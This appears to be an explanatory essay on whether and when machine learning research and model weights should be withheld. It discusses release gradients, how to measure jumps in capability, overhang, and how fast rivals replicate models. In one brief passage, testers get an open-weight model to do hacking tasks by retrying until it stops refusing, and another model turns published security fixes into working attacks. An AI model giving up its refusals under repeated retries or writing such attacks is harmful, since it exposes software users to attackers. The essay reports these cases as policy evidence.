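# When should publication of machine learning research be restricted?

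## What can be published, and what counts as a step change

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Its researchers have long published nearly everything they make, including papers, code, data and often the finished models. Toby Shevlane, whose Oxford doctoral thesis examined how AI researchers share their work, describes open sharing as routine and expected in the field. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, recount that researchers protested when the journal Nature Machine Intelligence launched behind a paywall, and that many top conferences were by then moving towards open review and demanding code and datasets.

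Open publication lets researchers build on one another's work, but it also makes dangerous results available to everyone at once. Biologists and computer security researchers faced this problem earlier and developed procedures for it, such as risk classes for microorganisms and private warnings to a software maker before a flaw becomes public. One proposal for machine learning would keep publication open for incremental progress and restrict only step changes, meaning results that achieve at once what would have taken many months on the earlier trend. Applying this rule requires specifying which acts count as publishing, since the word covers several, and how large an advance must be to count as a step change, since there is no obvious threshold.

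The norm of open publication has weakened for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that without public funding for computing power, a small set of actors would hold insights that are hard to publish. Xu (许, 2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports a count by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues, which found that over half of the 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion between 1998 and 2025 had never led a scientific paper or preprint. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their work, so it is stronger evidence that companies are publishing less in journals than that they are becoming more secretive. Nur Ahmed, a University of Arkansas researcher whom Xu quotes, says an AI company usually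 gains little by disclosing an advance, whereas a drug company can patent what it publishes.

Safety has since become a reason too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

### The parts of a publication

A group that has just trained a new model could share at least seven things: the bare fact that an approach works, a description of the method, the code, the training data, the test results, the weights, and access through an interface. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. With access through an interface, outsiders send the model text and read its replies while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

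In practice, groups do publish some parts of their work and withhold others. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, according to the company's statement in The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*. Test results can also be withheld separately. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside testers may publish about their models because they were worried about trade secrets. Many ordinary papers are incomplete too, and Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers or labs always publish a system others can run, or enough detail for a straightforward replication.

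*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of a generative AI system into three groups by what outsiders could do with them. The first is the model itself, meaning its weights and the ability to query or adapt it. The second helps outsiders analyse risk, and consists of the training data, documentation and evaluation results. Developers withhold these because of intellectual property, consent or privacy. The third helps outsiders rebuild the model, and includes the technical paper, training code, configuration settings and measurements logged during training. Developers withhold these because of intellectual property, competition or fear of misuse. Solaiman says the sorting is rough. For example, rebuilding exactly the same model also requires its original training data, which is in the second group.

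Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing a system on a six-level gradient, using systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Successive versions over a set period | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Simple use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
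| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes limited retraining | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, with other parts missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

At the fully closed end of the gradient, only a small group in the company knows that the system exists. This is the only position that keeps secret even the fact that something works.

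Staged release fits poorly among these levels because it describes timing, while the others describe what people can access. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate the two by treating every release as three choices: its content, its timing and its recipients. Their scheme is more useful for restrictions, since a lab can delay the weights by six months, send the code to a few trusted universities and publish the method immediately.

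Parts of a system that a developer withholds do not always stay private. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion meant to offer hosted access first and release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was serving by running tests through the company's interface.

The larger distinction is between publishing knowledge and releasing a model. A paper that explains a method without releasing the weights helps the few groups that can afford to train the model themselves. Releasing the weights lets anyone with suitable hardware use the model, but without an explanation, people learn less from them about how to build the next one. Much of the evidence about restriction concerns released models, so it only partly applies to papers.

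### What researchers thought they owed the public

Researchers rate these parts very differently. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed them for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in September and October 2019, during the staged release of GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated three items, drawn at random from a list of seven, on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

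Eighty-four percent of respondents chose the top of the scale for a high-level description of the method, compared with 22% for the trained model. Respondents also thought that results and detailed methods should almost always be public, and that sharing code and training data should be encouraged but not required. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

The survey also asked whether research institutions should review work before publication if it has some chance of adverse impacts. The review had to be a discussion that included the lead and senior authors, lasted at least an hour, and could change what the group did, for instance by leaving out parts of the research. Even with these requirements, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Many respondents must have believed both that methods should be published openly and that a serious review should come first.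 These views are compatible because a group can publish some parts of its research without publishing others.

These numbers are out of date, since they predate GPT-3. Respondents were more often academics, and less cited, than non-respondents. The review question was about the chance of harm, not the size of the advance, so the answers cannot show whether researchers would have accepted a rule about step changes.

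A smaller, earlier sample showed little initial agreement. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played an imaginary company's review panel and decided what to do with a hypothetical breakthrough consisting of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that 20 researchers, in what they call an unscientific sample, then split into significant groups behind three norms: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted circles. But the researchers agreed that any restrictions should follow one standard across the field rather than be left to each lab.

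### Compute, data, loss and perplexity

To say how large an advance is, one needs a measure of what went into a model and a measure of what came out.

The two inputs that matter most here are the dataset and training compute. The dataset is the collection of examples the model learns from, which for a language model is mostly text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the model's size and the amount of data the model processes.

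The most direct output measure for a language model is its loss. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). If it assigned probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The model's loss on a long text is the average over its words, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower this average.

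Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which expresses the same quantity in a more readable form. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures. Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, gives an example from LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that depend on a long passage. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6, which corresponds to a drop in loss from about 4.6 to about 2.15. The geometric average of the probability given to the right word rose from about 1% to nearly 12%. Zelikman puts human perplexity on the same test at roughly 1 to 2.

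The apparent size of a jump depends on whether it is measured in perplexity or in loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Going from 99 to 49.5 lowers perplexity by nearly fifty points, and going from 8.6 to 4.3 lowers it by about four, but both changes halve the perplexity and so lower the loss by 0.69. A trend that is straight in one unit can therefore curve in the other.

### The size of a jump, in months

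A jump can be measured by how much time it skips:

**jump in months = (result − trend value on that date) ÷ (trend's rise per month)**

If an index of model ability has been rising by 1 point a month and a new model scores 12 points above the trend on the day it appears, that is a 12-month jump. For a measure like loss, where lower is better, the same calculation applies with the signs reversed.

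A jump has to be measured from the trend, not from the last model. If the trend is 12 points a year and a lab that has published nothing for a year releases a model that scores 12 points higher than its last, the jump is zero, however dramatic the launch. The size of a jump also depends on whether the trend is the one seen by the public or by the company's staff. In a discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant expects AI systems to grow in usefulness fairly continuously inside companies and discontinuously outside them. If progress speeds up while companies keep to the same release schedule, each release will look like a bigger step to the public than it did to the staff. The public trend is the natural baseline for a rule about publication, because the rule concerns what outsiders gain. But under that baseline, a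 company's small private steps could add up to a result that counts as a jump.

If the threshold is a fixed number of months, larger leaps in ability will fall below it as the field accelerates. For example, if the index starts rising by 3 points a month, the same 12-point lead is a jump of only four months. Months are the right unit if the worry is that defenders lose time to prepare, but not if the worry is what the model can do.

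The same model can look like a huge step on one test and a small one on another. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 cut the loss by about 2.4. On WikiText-103, which is built from Wikipedia articles, Zelikman reports that it moved the best perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48, a drop in loss of less than 0.05. That figure somewhat understates GPT-2's improvement, because the earlier record-holder had trained specifically on WikiText-103 and GPT-2 had not. Still, people who called GPT-2 unimpressive and people who called it alarming could both cite a figure. Tests with a maximum score can also hide progress, because a model that already scores near 100% has no room for a large jump.

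### More resources, new algorithms, new data

Jumps of equal size can have different causes, and the cause affects which part of a publication gives the advance away.

The simplest cause of a step change is training the same kind of model with far more compute on a far larger dataset. According to *AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of these inputs, training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. GPT-2 is an example. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that it contained no algorithmic contribution, but that seeing how strong a scaled-up model had become was still an important contribution. Lowe doubted that a colleague shown one of its stories the week before would have believed a machine wrote it. With a jump like this, the method may already be public, and others learn that spending more on it improves results, and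 roughly how much to spend.

A new algorithm gets more out of the same resources. The standard example is Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's large language models. In Xu's report, the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla treats it as a cautionary tale for companies, because nobody paid Google for the idea. With an algorithm, the valuable part is the description of the method, which can fit in a few pages. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points to a later example, the "reasoning" systems that work through a problem at length before answering, whose gains did not depend on a larger initial training run.

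New data can also produce a step change. More of the same text counts as a resource, but a different kind of example, such as worked solutions instead of bare answers, can teach a model something that more of the old text would not. In that case, a rival would want the dataset or the recipe for making it. Real advances usually combine all of these, so a rule that treats them differently is hard to apply.

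### The proposal and its rivals

Under this proposal, results on or near the public trend stay public by default. A group with a result far above the trend would withhold some or all of the parts others need to repeat or use it. The restriction applies above all to jumps that come from much larger datasets or training runs. This outline does not settle how many months ahead of the trend count as a jump, which parts to withhold, or for how long.

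Under an open-by-default rule, whoever wants to withhold research must justify doing so. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, defends this position for a model like GPT-3 in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It judged release a net good because it would allow more safety research on such models. The rule can allow exceptions. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepts that suppressing access is right for certain types of dangerous technology, but argues that GPT-2 was not one of them.

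Under a closed-by-default policy, a group keeps each result private unless it finds a reason to share it. A related view is that the default should change over time. In an early email that Willison (2024) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment. On this view, even a modest advance should stay private if it comes late enough.

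Case-by-case review has no such default. Google's stated policy in 2019, as Whittlestone and Ovadya quote it, was generally to share research, but first to review its potential for abuse by considering the scale of benefit against the downside, how unusual the work was, and how harm could be limited. This kind of review can include facts that a trend line leaves out, but it is much harder for an outsider to predict or check.

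An explicit early statement of the increments-and-jumps rule is hard to find. The closest source is Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which recommends that authors state how large their contribution is and how much computation they used, since the amount of computation indicates what others would need to train a similar model. It proposes that authors give original thought to harmful consequences in proportion to their contribution. For an incremental advance, a short statement citing earlier discussions may be enough. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the paper, defended the idea in an interview with Harris in *Should all AI research be published?* (2021), partly because the vast majority of machine learning research is incremental and a norm that demands much effort for every paper will not last.

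That rule sets how much thought a paper needs, but the newer proposal uses it to decide what to withhold. The Partnership on AI's white paper instead leaves delay and withholding to a separate review, which would look at a paper's risk however small its advance. This may be because, as a footnote points out, a small improvement to a technology already known for harmful uses could push it past a tipping point into widespread use.

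## The case for keeping incremental progress public

Most machine learning papers report results on or near the existing trend, so a rule that restricts only step changes would leave most papers unrestricted. The arguments for publishing incremental results are that society and defenders can adapt to small changes, outsiders can find errors in published work, other groups would soon make the same advance anyway, and hidden progress can build up and later appear as a jump. The numerical estimates given for the arguments about error-checking and hidden progress are guesses.

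### Time to adapt

When a new ability appears, defenders have to notice how it could be misused, work out a response and persuade others to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this is harder in AI than in computer security, where a software maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which a software patch can't change. For example, criminals have used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and the fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice.

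Suppose that defenders need six months to answer each new ability, and that an index of AI ability rises by 12 points a year. If the points arrive one a month, defenders are always about six points behind. If all 12 arrive together once a year, defenders are 12 points behind for six months and caught up for the other six. The average gap is six points either way, but the peak is twice as high when the points arrive together. So small steps are safer only if doubling the gap more than doubles the harm. This is plausible because defenders have limited staff and attention. A bank that can cope with one new kind of fraud at a time may fail against twelve at once. Small steps also give warning. A bank that has met a voice generator good enough to fool people for ten seconds can guess that more convincing ones will follow.

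Attackers need time to put published research to use. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, describe the path to harm in stages. Attackers learn that an ability exists and believe it will help them, then find the skills and tools to use it, and then keep using it because they find it worthwhile. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had been public for three years when they wrote, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

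The adaptation argument assumes that society catches up between steps, which may not happen. In a podcast interview that Tom Reed summarises, the guest argues that people are so far from fully adopting current models that society could spend years learning to use them even if companies stopped training new ones. If defences lag as badly as adoption, spreading a year's progress over twelve monthly steps would help defenders only a little. A single jump of the same size would still be worse, because it would leave them just as far behind with less warning.

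Gradual publication also does little good where no affordable defence exists. The best reply is that research on such subjects should be restricted however small the advance. The argument for gradual publication would then still hold for the rest of the field.

### Checking by outsiders

Publication lets other people find mistakes. Many ideas in machine learning fail when another group tries them, and some work for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave. Batch normalisation, a widely used way of making training more stable, arguably works for such other reasons. Incremental results are easier to check because a group with similar resources can repeat the experiment and compare the outcome with results it already knows. Few outsiders could reproduce a large advance that came from a training run many times larger than anyone else's.

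Outsiders most need to check what models can do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in 2023 that sharing this information reduces risk significantly, even if it also draws more investment into AI. He included test tasks, test results, descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements that a tester could not easily separate from the results.

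Christiano argued that companies that underestimate their own models will spend too little on precautions. Debates about how tightly to guard a model's weights depend on how much damage a leak could do. A developer may trust a test too much because it wrongly believes its model cannot distinguish the test from real use. Governments, too, respond largely to demonstrated AI capabilities.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it would cause. He expected the benefits to be larger because people who work with models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Enthusiasts were also already pushing so hard that shortages of chips, money and trained staff limited how much more enthusiasm could speed up progress.

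This ratio applies to information about capabilities, not to every paper near the trend. A paper on how to train the same model 5% more cheaply would help developers directly and teach the public little about danger. Christiano's guess best supports sharing test results, and it supports sharing code and training methods only where testers need them.

Checking also helps developers. Ideas for improving models are plentiful but most fail, so developers benefit from a successful replication, which gives them scarce knowledge about what works. Someone who wants to slow the field down could therefore object to replications even more than to the original papers. But outsiders need the same knowledge to judge what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are wary of publication, note that openness gives the public some view of the projects inside laboratories, and that the public needs this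 view to hold laboratories accountable.

### Whether someone else would find it anyway

Research groups doing incremental work share most of their tools, data and open problems, so several are likely to be close to the same advance. If a rival would find it in two months, withholding it gains at most two months, and outsiders can't check it in the meantime.

The history of chain-of-thought prompting shows how hard it is to tell whether this is true. This technique improves a language model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps. Christiano wrote that people discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, cites the same example to argue the opposite. According to the post, chain of thought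 took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, and this delay drastically slowed progress.

Both accounts can be right about the dates, since many people may discover an idea long before the field adopts it. They differ on what caused the delay. Christiano blamed limited access to GPT-3 and said the technique did not yet work very well. If he was right, the early discoverers would have changed little by publicising the technique widely. But if laboratories would have used the idea as soon as they knew of it, the discoverers' silence delayed them by years. The technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, which favours Christiano's explanation.

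Conjecture also makes the more general argument that researchers should not assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and before ChatGPT, machine learning had few researchers at its leading edge and little commercial pressure. This objection is weaker in 2026 because machine learning now has that competition.

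Shevlane and Dafoe object that, however fast rivals work, researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore both the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing and the thought that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They think a researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous finding. Each reasons that the other nine will publish, so its own silence would change nothing. All ten then publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. Each laboratory predicted the others correctly, but only because they all reasoned the same way.

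Shevlane and Dafoe take into account the chance that attackers would discover something by themselves. A finding that attackers could easily make on their own is less worth hiding than one that only a few leading laboratories could make. But they object to researchers treating other researchers' choices as if they couldn't be changed.

A defender of open increments can accept all this, because the proposal is itself a rule for the whole field. Its supporters must then show that the field is better off when everyone publishes increments than when nobody does. They can appeal to adaptation, checking and overhang, but not to the smallness of a single paper. Giving up that last argument is a real loss for them, since "it was only incremental" is probably the first excuse a researcher would think of.

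The field-wide question also has a weakness, because nobody can make the whole field follow the answer. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem. Some groups may agree to withhold a kind of research while others ignore the agreement and gain a competitive edge. A laboratory that withholds alone may bear all the disadvantages of withholding and see the finding appear anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe's test therefore suits a conference or a regulator, which can set a rule for many groups, better than one laboratory with no power over its rivals.

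### How hidden progress becomes a jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. According to the post, a limit on training compute would lead to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly lifted it or laboratories evaded it, and only if progress could then largely return to where it would have been without the limit.

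Secrecy can produce an overhang even when training is not limited. Suppose three laboratories each make four different discoveries, each worth one month of progress. If they all publish, all three move forward 12 months together. If none publishes, each is four months ahead of the public trend. A laboratory that then obtains the others' secrets, by hiring their staff or buying a rival, gains eight months at once. When it releases a model, the public sees a 12-month jump, although each discovery was worth only one month.

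An overhang can also form because people underestimate what existing models can do. Christiano's example was language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, a small extra investment could later bring a large improvement. Working on agents earlier would use up the easy gains, so later progress would be slower.

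He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day in 2023, later progress would slow by about 0.5 days, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more, because researchers could study systems closer to the ones they worried about and policymakers would be paying more attention.

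If r is the number of days that come back for each day of acceleration, and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one, then:

**net effect = −1 + r × v**

The −1 is the day lost now, and r × v is the value of the time returned later. With Christiano's central guesses of r = 0.5 and v = 2, the net effect is zero. The table shows the net effect for other values.

| Days returned (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
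|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration breaks even when r equals 1 ÷ v. At v = 2, Christiano's range for r gives anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, so the estimate does not settle whether acceleration helps or harms. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, partly because he thought people could follow an agent's steps more easily than the inner workings of a larger model. But he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding agents up for the sake of safety, and he thought that by 2023 accelerating AI in general was harmful in expectation.

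He was more confident about the past. If humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and more but worse computers, he thought the risk would have been lower. Further scaling would have been prohibitively expensive and easier to regulate.

Christiano's estimate cannot justify publishing every increment, because the number of days returned, r, depends on how neglected an area is. He reasoned that r must average zero across all forms of progress, because if everything moves forward by one day, powerful AI arrives one day sooner and no time is returned. In neglected areas r is above zero because investment can easily grow later, and in heavily funded areas it is below zero. He guessed that r was above zero for software progress in general and well below zero for better computer chips. Slower progress later is therefore much more likely to offset the acceleration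 from a paper in a neglected area of machine learning than from a paper on a technique that every large company is already refining.

By that reasoning, his figure for agents is out of date. Agents have gone from a neglected experiment in early 2023 to a main product of the leading AI companies in 2026, so their r has probably fallen well below 0.5 and could be negative. The value of v has probably fallen too, because 2026 is already part of the later period whose days were supposed to be worth more. With r = 0.2 and v = 1.5, for example, the net effect is −0.7. Christiano expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times after 2023, so v may still be well above 1. But even at v = 4, r would have to be at least 0.25 to break even.

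The guess that sharing capability information does 5 to 10 times more good than harm has probably held up better, though nobody has measured either the good or the harm. Christiano thought such information mattered most in the few years after 2023, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise, and he expected dangerous abilities to become clearer with time. The benefit is therefore lower now, but so is the harm, because investors already put so much money into AI that one more published test result would hardly increase their investment.

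### Whether the lost time comes back

Conjecture's post rejects the idea that closing an overhang makes up for the acceleration. It argues that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, and that a small push early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. The second claim is true of ability, where the gap keeps growing, but not of time. If ability doubles every year and an increment raises it by 10% today, every later threshold arrives about seven weeks earlier (log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years), whether it was two years away or twenty.

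Conjecture would be right if growth were faster than exponential, as it might be if better AI sped up AI research, because early increments would then save much more time than late ones. Suppose the rate at which ability grows is proportional to the square of ability, so that ability would become infinite after a finite time. Raising ability by 10% today would shorten that time by one eleventh, which is two years if 22 years remain but only about two months if two years remain.

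No time is regained on either curve, so r is zero for both. It can be above zero only if progress also depends on things that a new idea cannot speed up much, such as building chip factories and training researchers. Christiano thought these mattered a great deal.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 post about pausing large training runs, disputes the claim that development would catch up after a pause. It argues that an overhang is a side effect of slowing down, so people should assume it is smaller than the direct effect, the time gained, until someone shows otherwise. A pause would also reduce demand for chips, research, infrastructure and staff. Much of the work delayed by the pause has to happen in sequence, so laboratories could not do it all at once when the pause ended.

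A commenter on the post replied with an estimate of how much larger the next training run could be after a three-year pause. A dollar might buy 64 times as much computing, better algorithms might multiply the effect by another 64, and companies might be willing to spend eight times as much on one run, which together would make the run about 32,000 times larger in effect. The post's author answered that chips would not improve at the usual rate during a pause, because chip makers plan around the demand they expect. Another commenter thought that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave most of that demand in place.

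There is little historical evidence for dramatic catch-up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then returned progress to that trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a car broke the record using a jet engine, which engineers had developed for military aircraft in the meantime. Records then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

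AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for instance, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Bans also drive away investors and talented people and shrink the market for whatever the technology depends on.

These reasons apply much less to withheld papers. A laboratory that keeps an incremental result to itself does not deter investors, drive students into other fields or buy fewer chips. The funding, talent and computing power needed for a catch-up keep growing, so secrecy should produce an overhang more easily than a ban would. Secrecy also gains less time than a ban, because the laboratory that made the discovery keeps using it.

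### Small pieces that add up

A rule that restricts only jumps in progress can miss a danger that arrives gradually. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the slow drip problem, noting that research often advances so continuously that it is difficult to separate what is dangerous from what is not. Suppose a field produces twelve papers that each add one month of progress. None of them is a jump, because each becomes part of the trend that people use to measure the next. At the end of the year, the public has everything that a 12-month jump would have given it.

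A rule that restricts only jumps in capability still lets the field reach the same point in small steps over a year. For harms that people can adapt to, this is the intended result, because defenders have that year to prepare. The rule doesn't help when the end point is dangerous however slowly the field reaches it. Those cases would need a second test, based on what a system can do rather than how quickly the field got there.

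Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a composition problem, in which two independent pieces of research that seem harmless combine to enable serious misuse. They suspect that this problem is especially hard to manage in machine learning because of transfer learning, in which developers reuse what a model learned from one task to do another. Research can also combine with weaknesses in existing technology. In the United States, for example, callers could easily fake the number that appears on a telephone, which made a cloned voice more useful for impersonating a relative.

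The last step that makes misuse practical can be very small. Researchers had been able to generate fairly realistic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it without technical skill. The websites were a minor research advance, but they helped people who set up fake accounts. Those people had often used photographs of real people, which others could trace with a reverse image search, whereas a generated face has no original to find.

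Withholding selected papers would not stop people from combining harmless results into something dangerous, because a reviewer who sees one result cannot know what someone will later combine it with. Preventing such combinations would require withholding nearly everything, and even then they could happen inside a laboratory. When the results are public, defenders also have a chance to notice the combination. But attackers may need to succeed only once, and wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet.

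They answer that careful release could still reduce harm substantially if it slowed the spread of harmful uses, even without solving either problem. For incremental work, this suggests publishing the paper and considering separately whether to release an easy-to-use tool. The face websites did harm by removing the need for skill, and a rule that kept only papers open would not have covered them.

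### Withholding increments as well

Some people would keep incremental advances private too. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company generally did not publish research aimed at improving AI's general capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. This included work on making language models more efficient and on improving reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The policy did not distinguish between small and large advances.

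Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun releasing Claude, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. So the company withheld research advances of any size, but based the model's release on how far it was ahead of public systems, much as a rule about jumps would require. The company has since released models that lead the field. Secrecy about methods also protects a company from competitors, so the policy is weak evidence that withholding increments is good for safety.

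On a stricter version of this view, the test is whether a paper helps the people trying to make AI safe more than it helps the people trying to make AI powerful. Far more people and money go into making AI powerful, so a general improvement will usually help that side more. By this test, a small general improvement is still usually harmful, though only slightly. It also matters little that an idea is already public, because many researchers may not have noticed it, and another paper draws their attention to it.

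The best argument for publishing incremental progress is that secrecy would hurt independent safety researchers, who depend on published work much more than researchers at large laboratories, who hear about advances from their colleagues. If incremental advances go unpublished, safety researchers may prepare for the wrong systems. Some of them did not foresee the first popular language model agents in 2023, even though others in the field had expected something similar.

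It is also hard to speed up AI by accident. Most published ideas make no difference to the leading systems, and researchers tend to ignore a new idea until someone gives strong evidence that it works. If a few papers account for most of the acceleration, withholding the rest would barely slow AI down but would still keep outsiders from understanding the field. A general policy of secrecy makes more sense if many papers each contribute a little, as they might in work on training efficiency, where savings of a few percent compound. Ten independent savings of 5% each would cut the cost of training a model by about 40%.

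## The case for withholding large jumps

People who would withhold large jumps rely on two claims: that defenders cannot adapt to a jump in time, and that withholding it would give them the time they need. The second claim is most plausible when the jump came from a very large training run, because few groups can afford to repeat one. It is also easier to check than the first, because researchers have measured how long followers take to catch up with a leading model.

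### What defenders would do with the time

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the months before open-weight models reach the same level as preparation time. Defenders with access to the closed models can look for and fix flaws in their own systems while attackers do not yet have an equally strong model without safeguards.

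Security fixes take time to reach users, and they can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time for users to install a fix, as well as time to write it.

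Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that delaying release could also slow the access ratchet long enough for society to build up what they call a "sociotechnical immune system".

Publishing a model's weights widens access all at once. As AISI points out, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The safeguards trained into the model are weak protection. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers tried again until it complied.

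A lab can reverse a decision to withhold a model by publishing it later, but it cannot undo publication. This matters most for a large jump, since even the developer may not know what the model can do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

Delaying publication helps only if someone can use the time to prepare. Governments could, for example, set up checks on DNA orders so that a person with a recipe for a pathogen could not obtain the parts. But some abilities may favour attackers however long defenders prepare, in which case a short delay would only postpone the harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

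### How long it took to rebuild GPT-3

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, is the best-documented case of others catching up with a large jump. OpenAI published the method but withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset. Outsiders had rebuilt GPT-2, its much cheaper predecessor, within months.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, traces the development of GPT-3 and eight similar models up to late 2022. Cottier recorded when each group finished its model, how much computing it used, how many people worked on it and what the group published, then estimated what had helped or slowed development. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same design as the original, was trained from scratch and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.

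DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after publication. It was also the first equally good model whose weights outside researchers could obtain. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built a comparable model on its own in those two years.

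Computing was the main obstacle, followed by skilled staff. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on computing in total, including experiments and failed attempts. The corresponding estimates for OPT-175B were lower, at $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because Meta had newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. The raw dataset would have cost only about $660,000.

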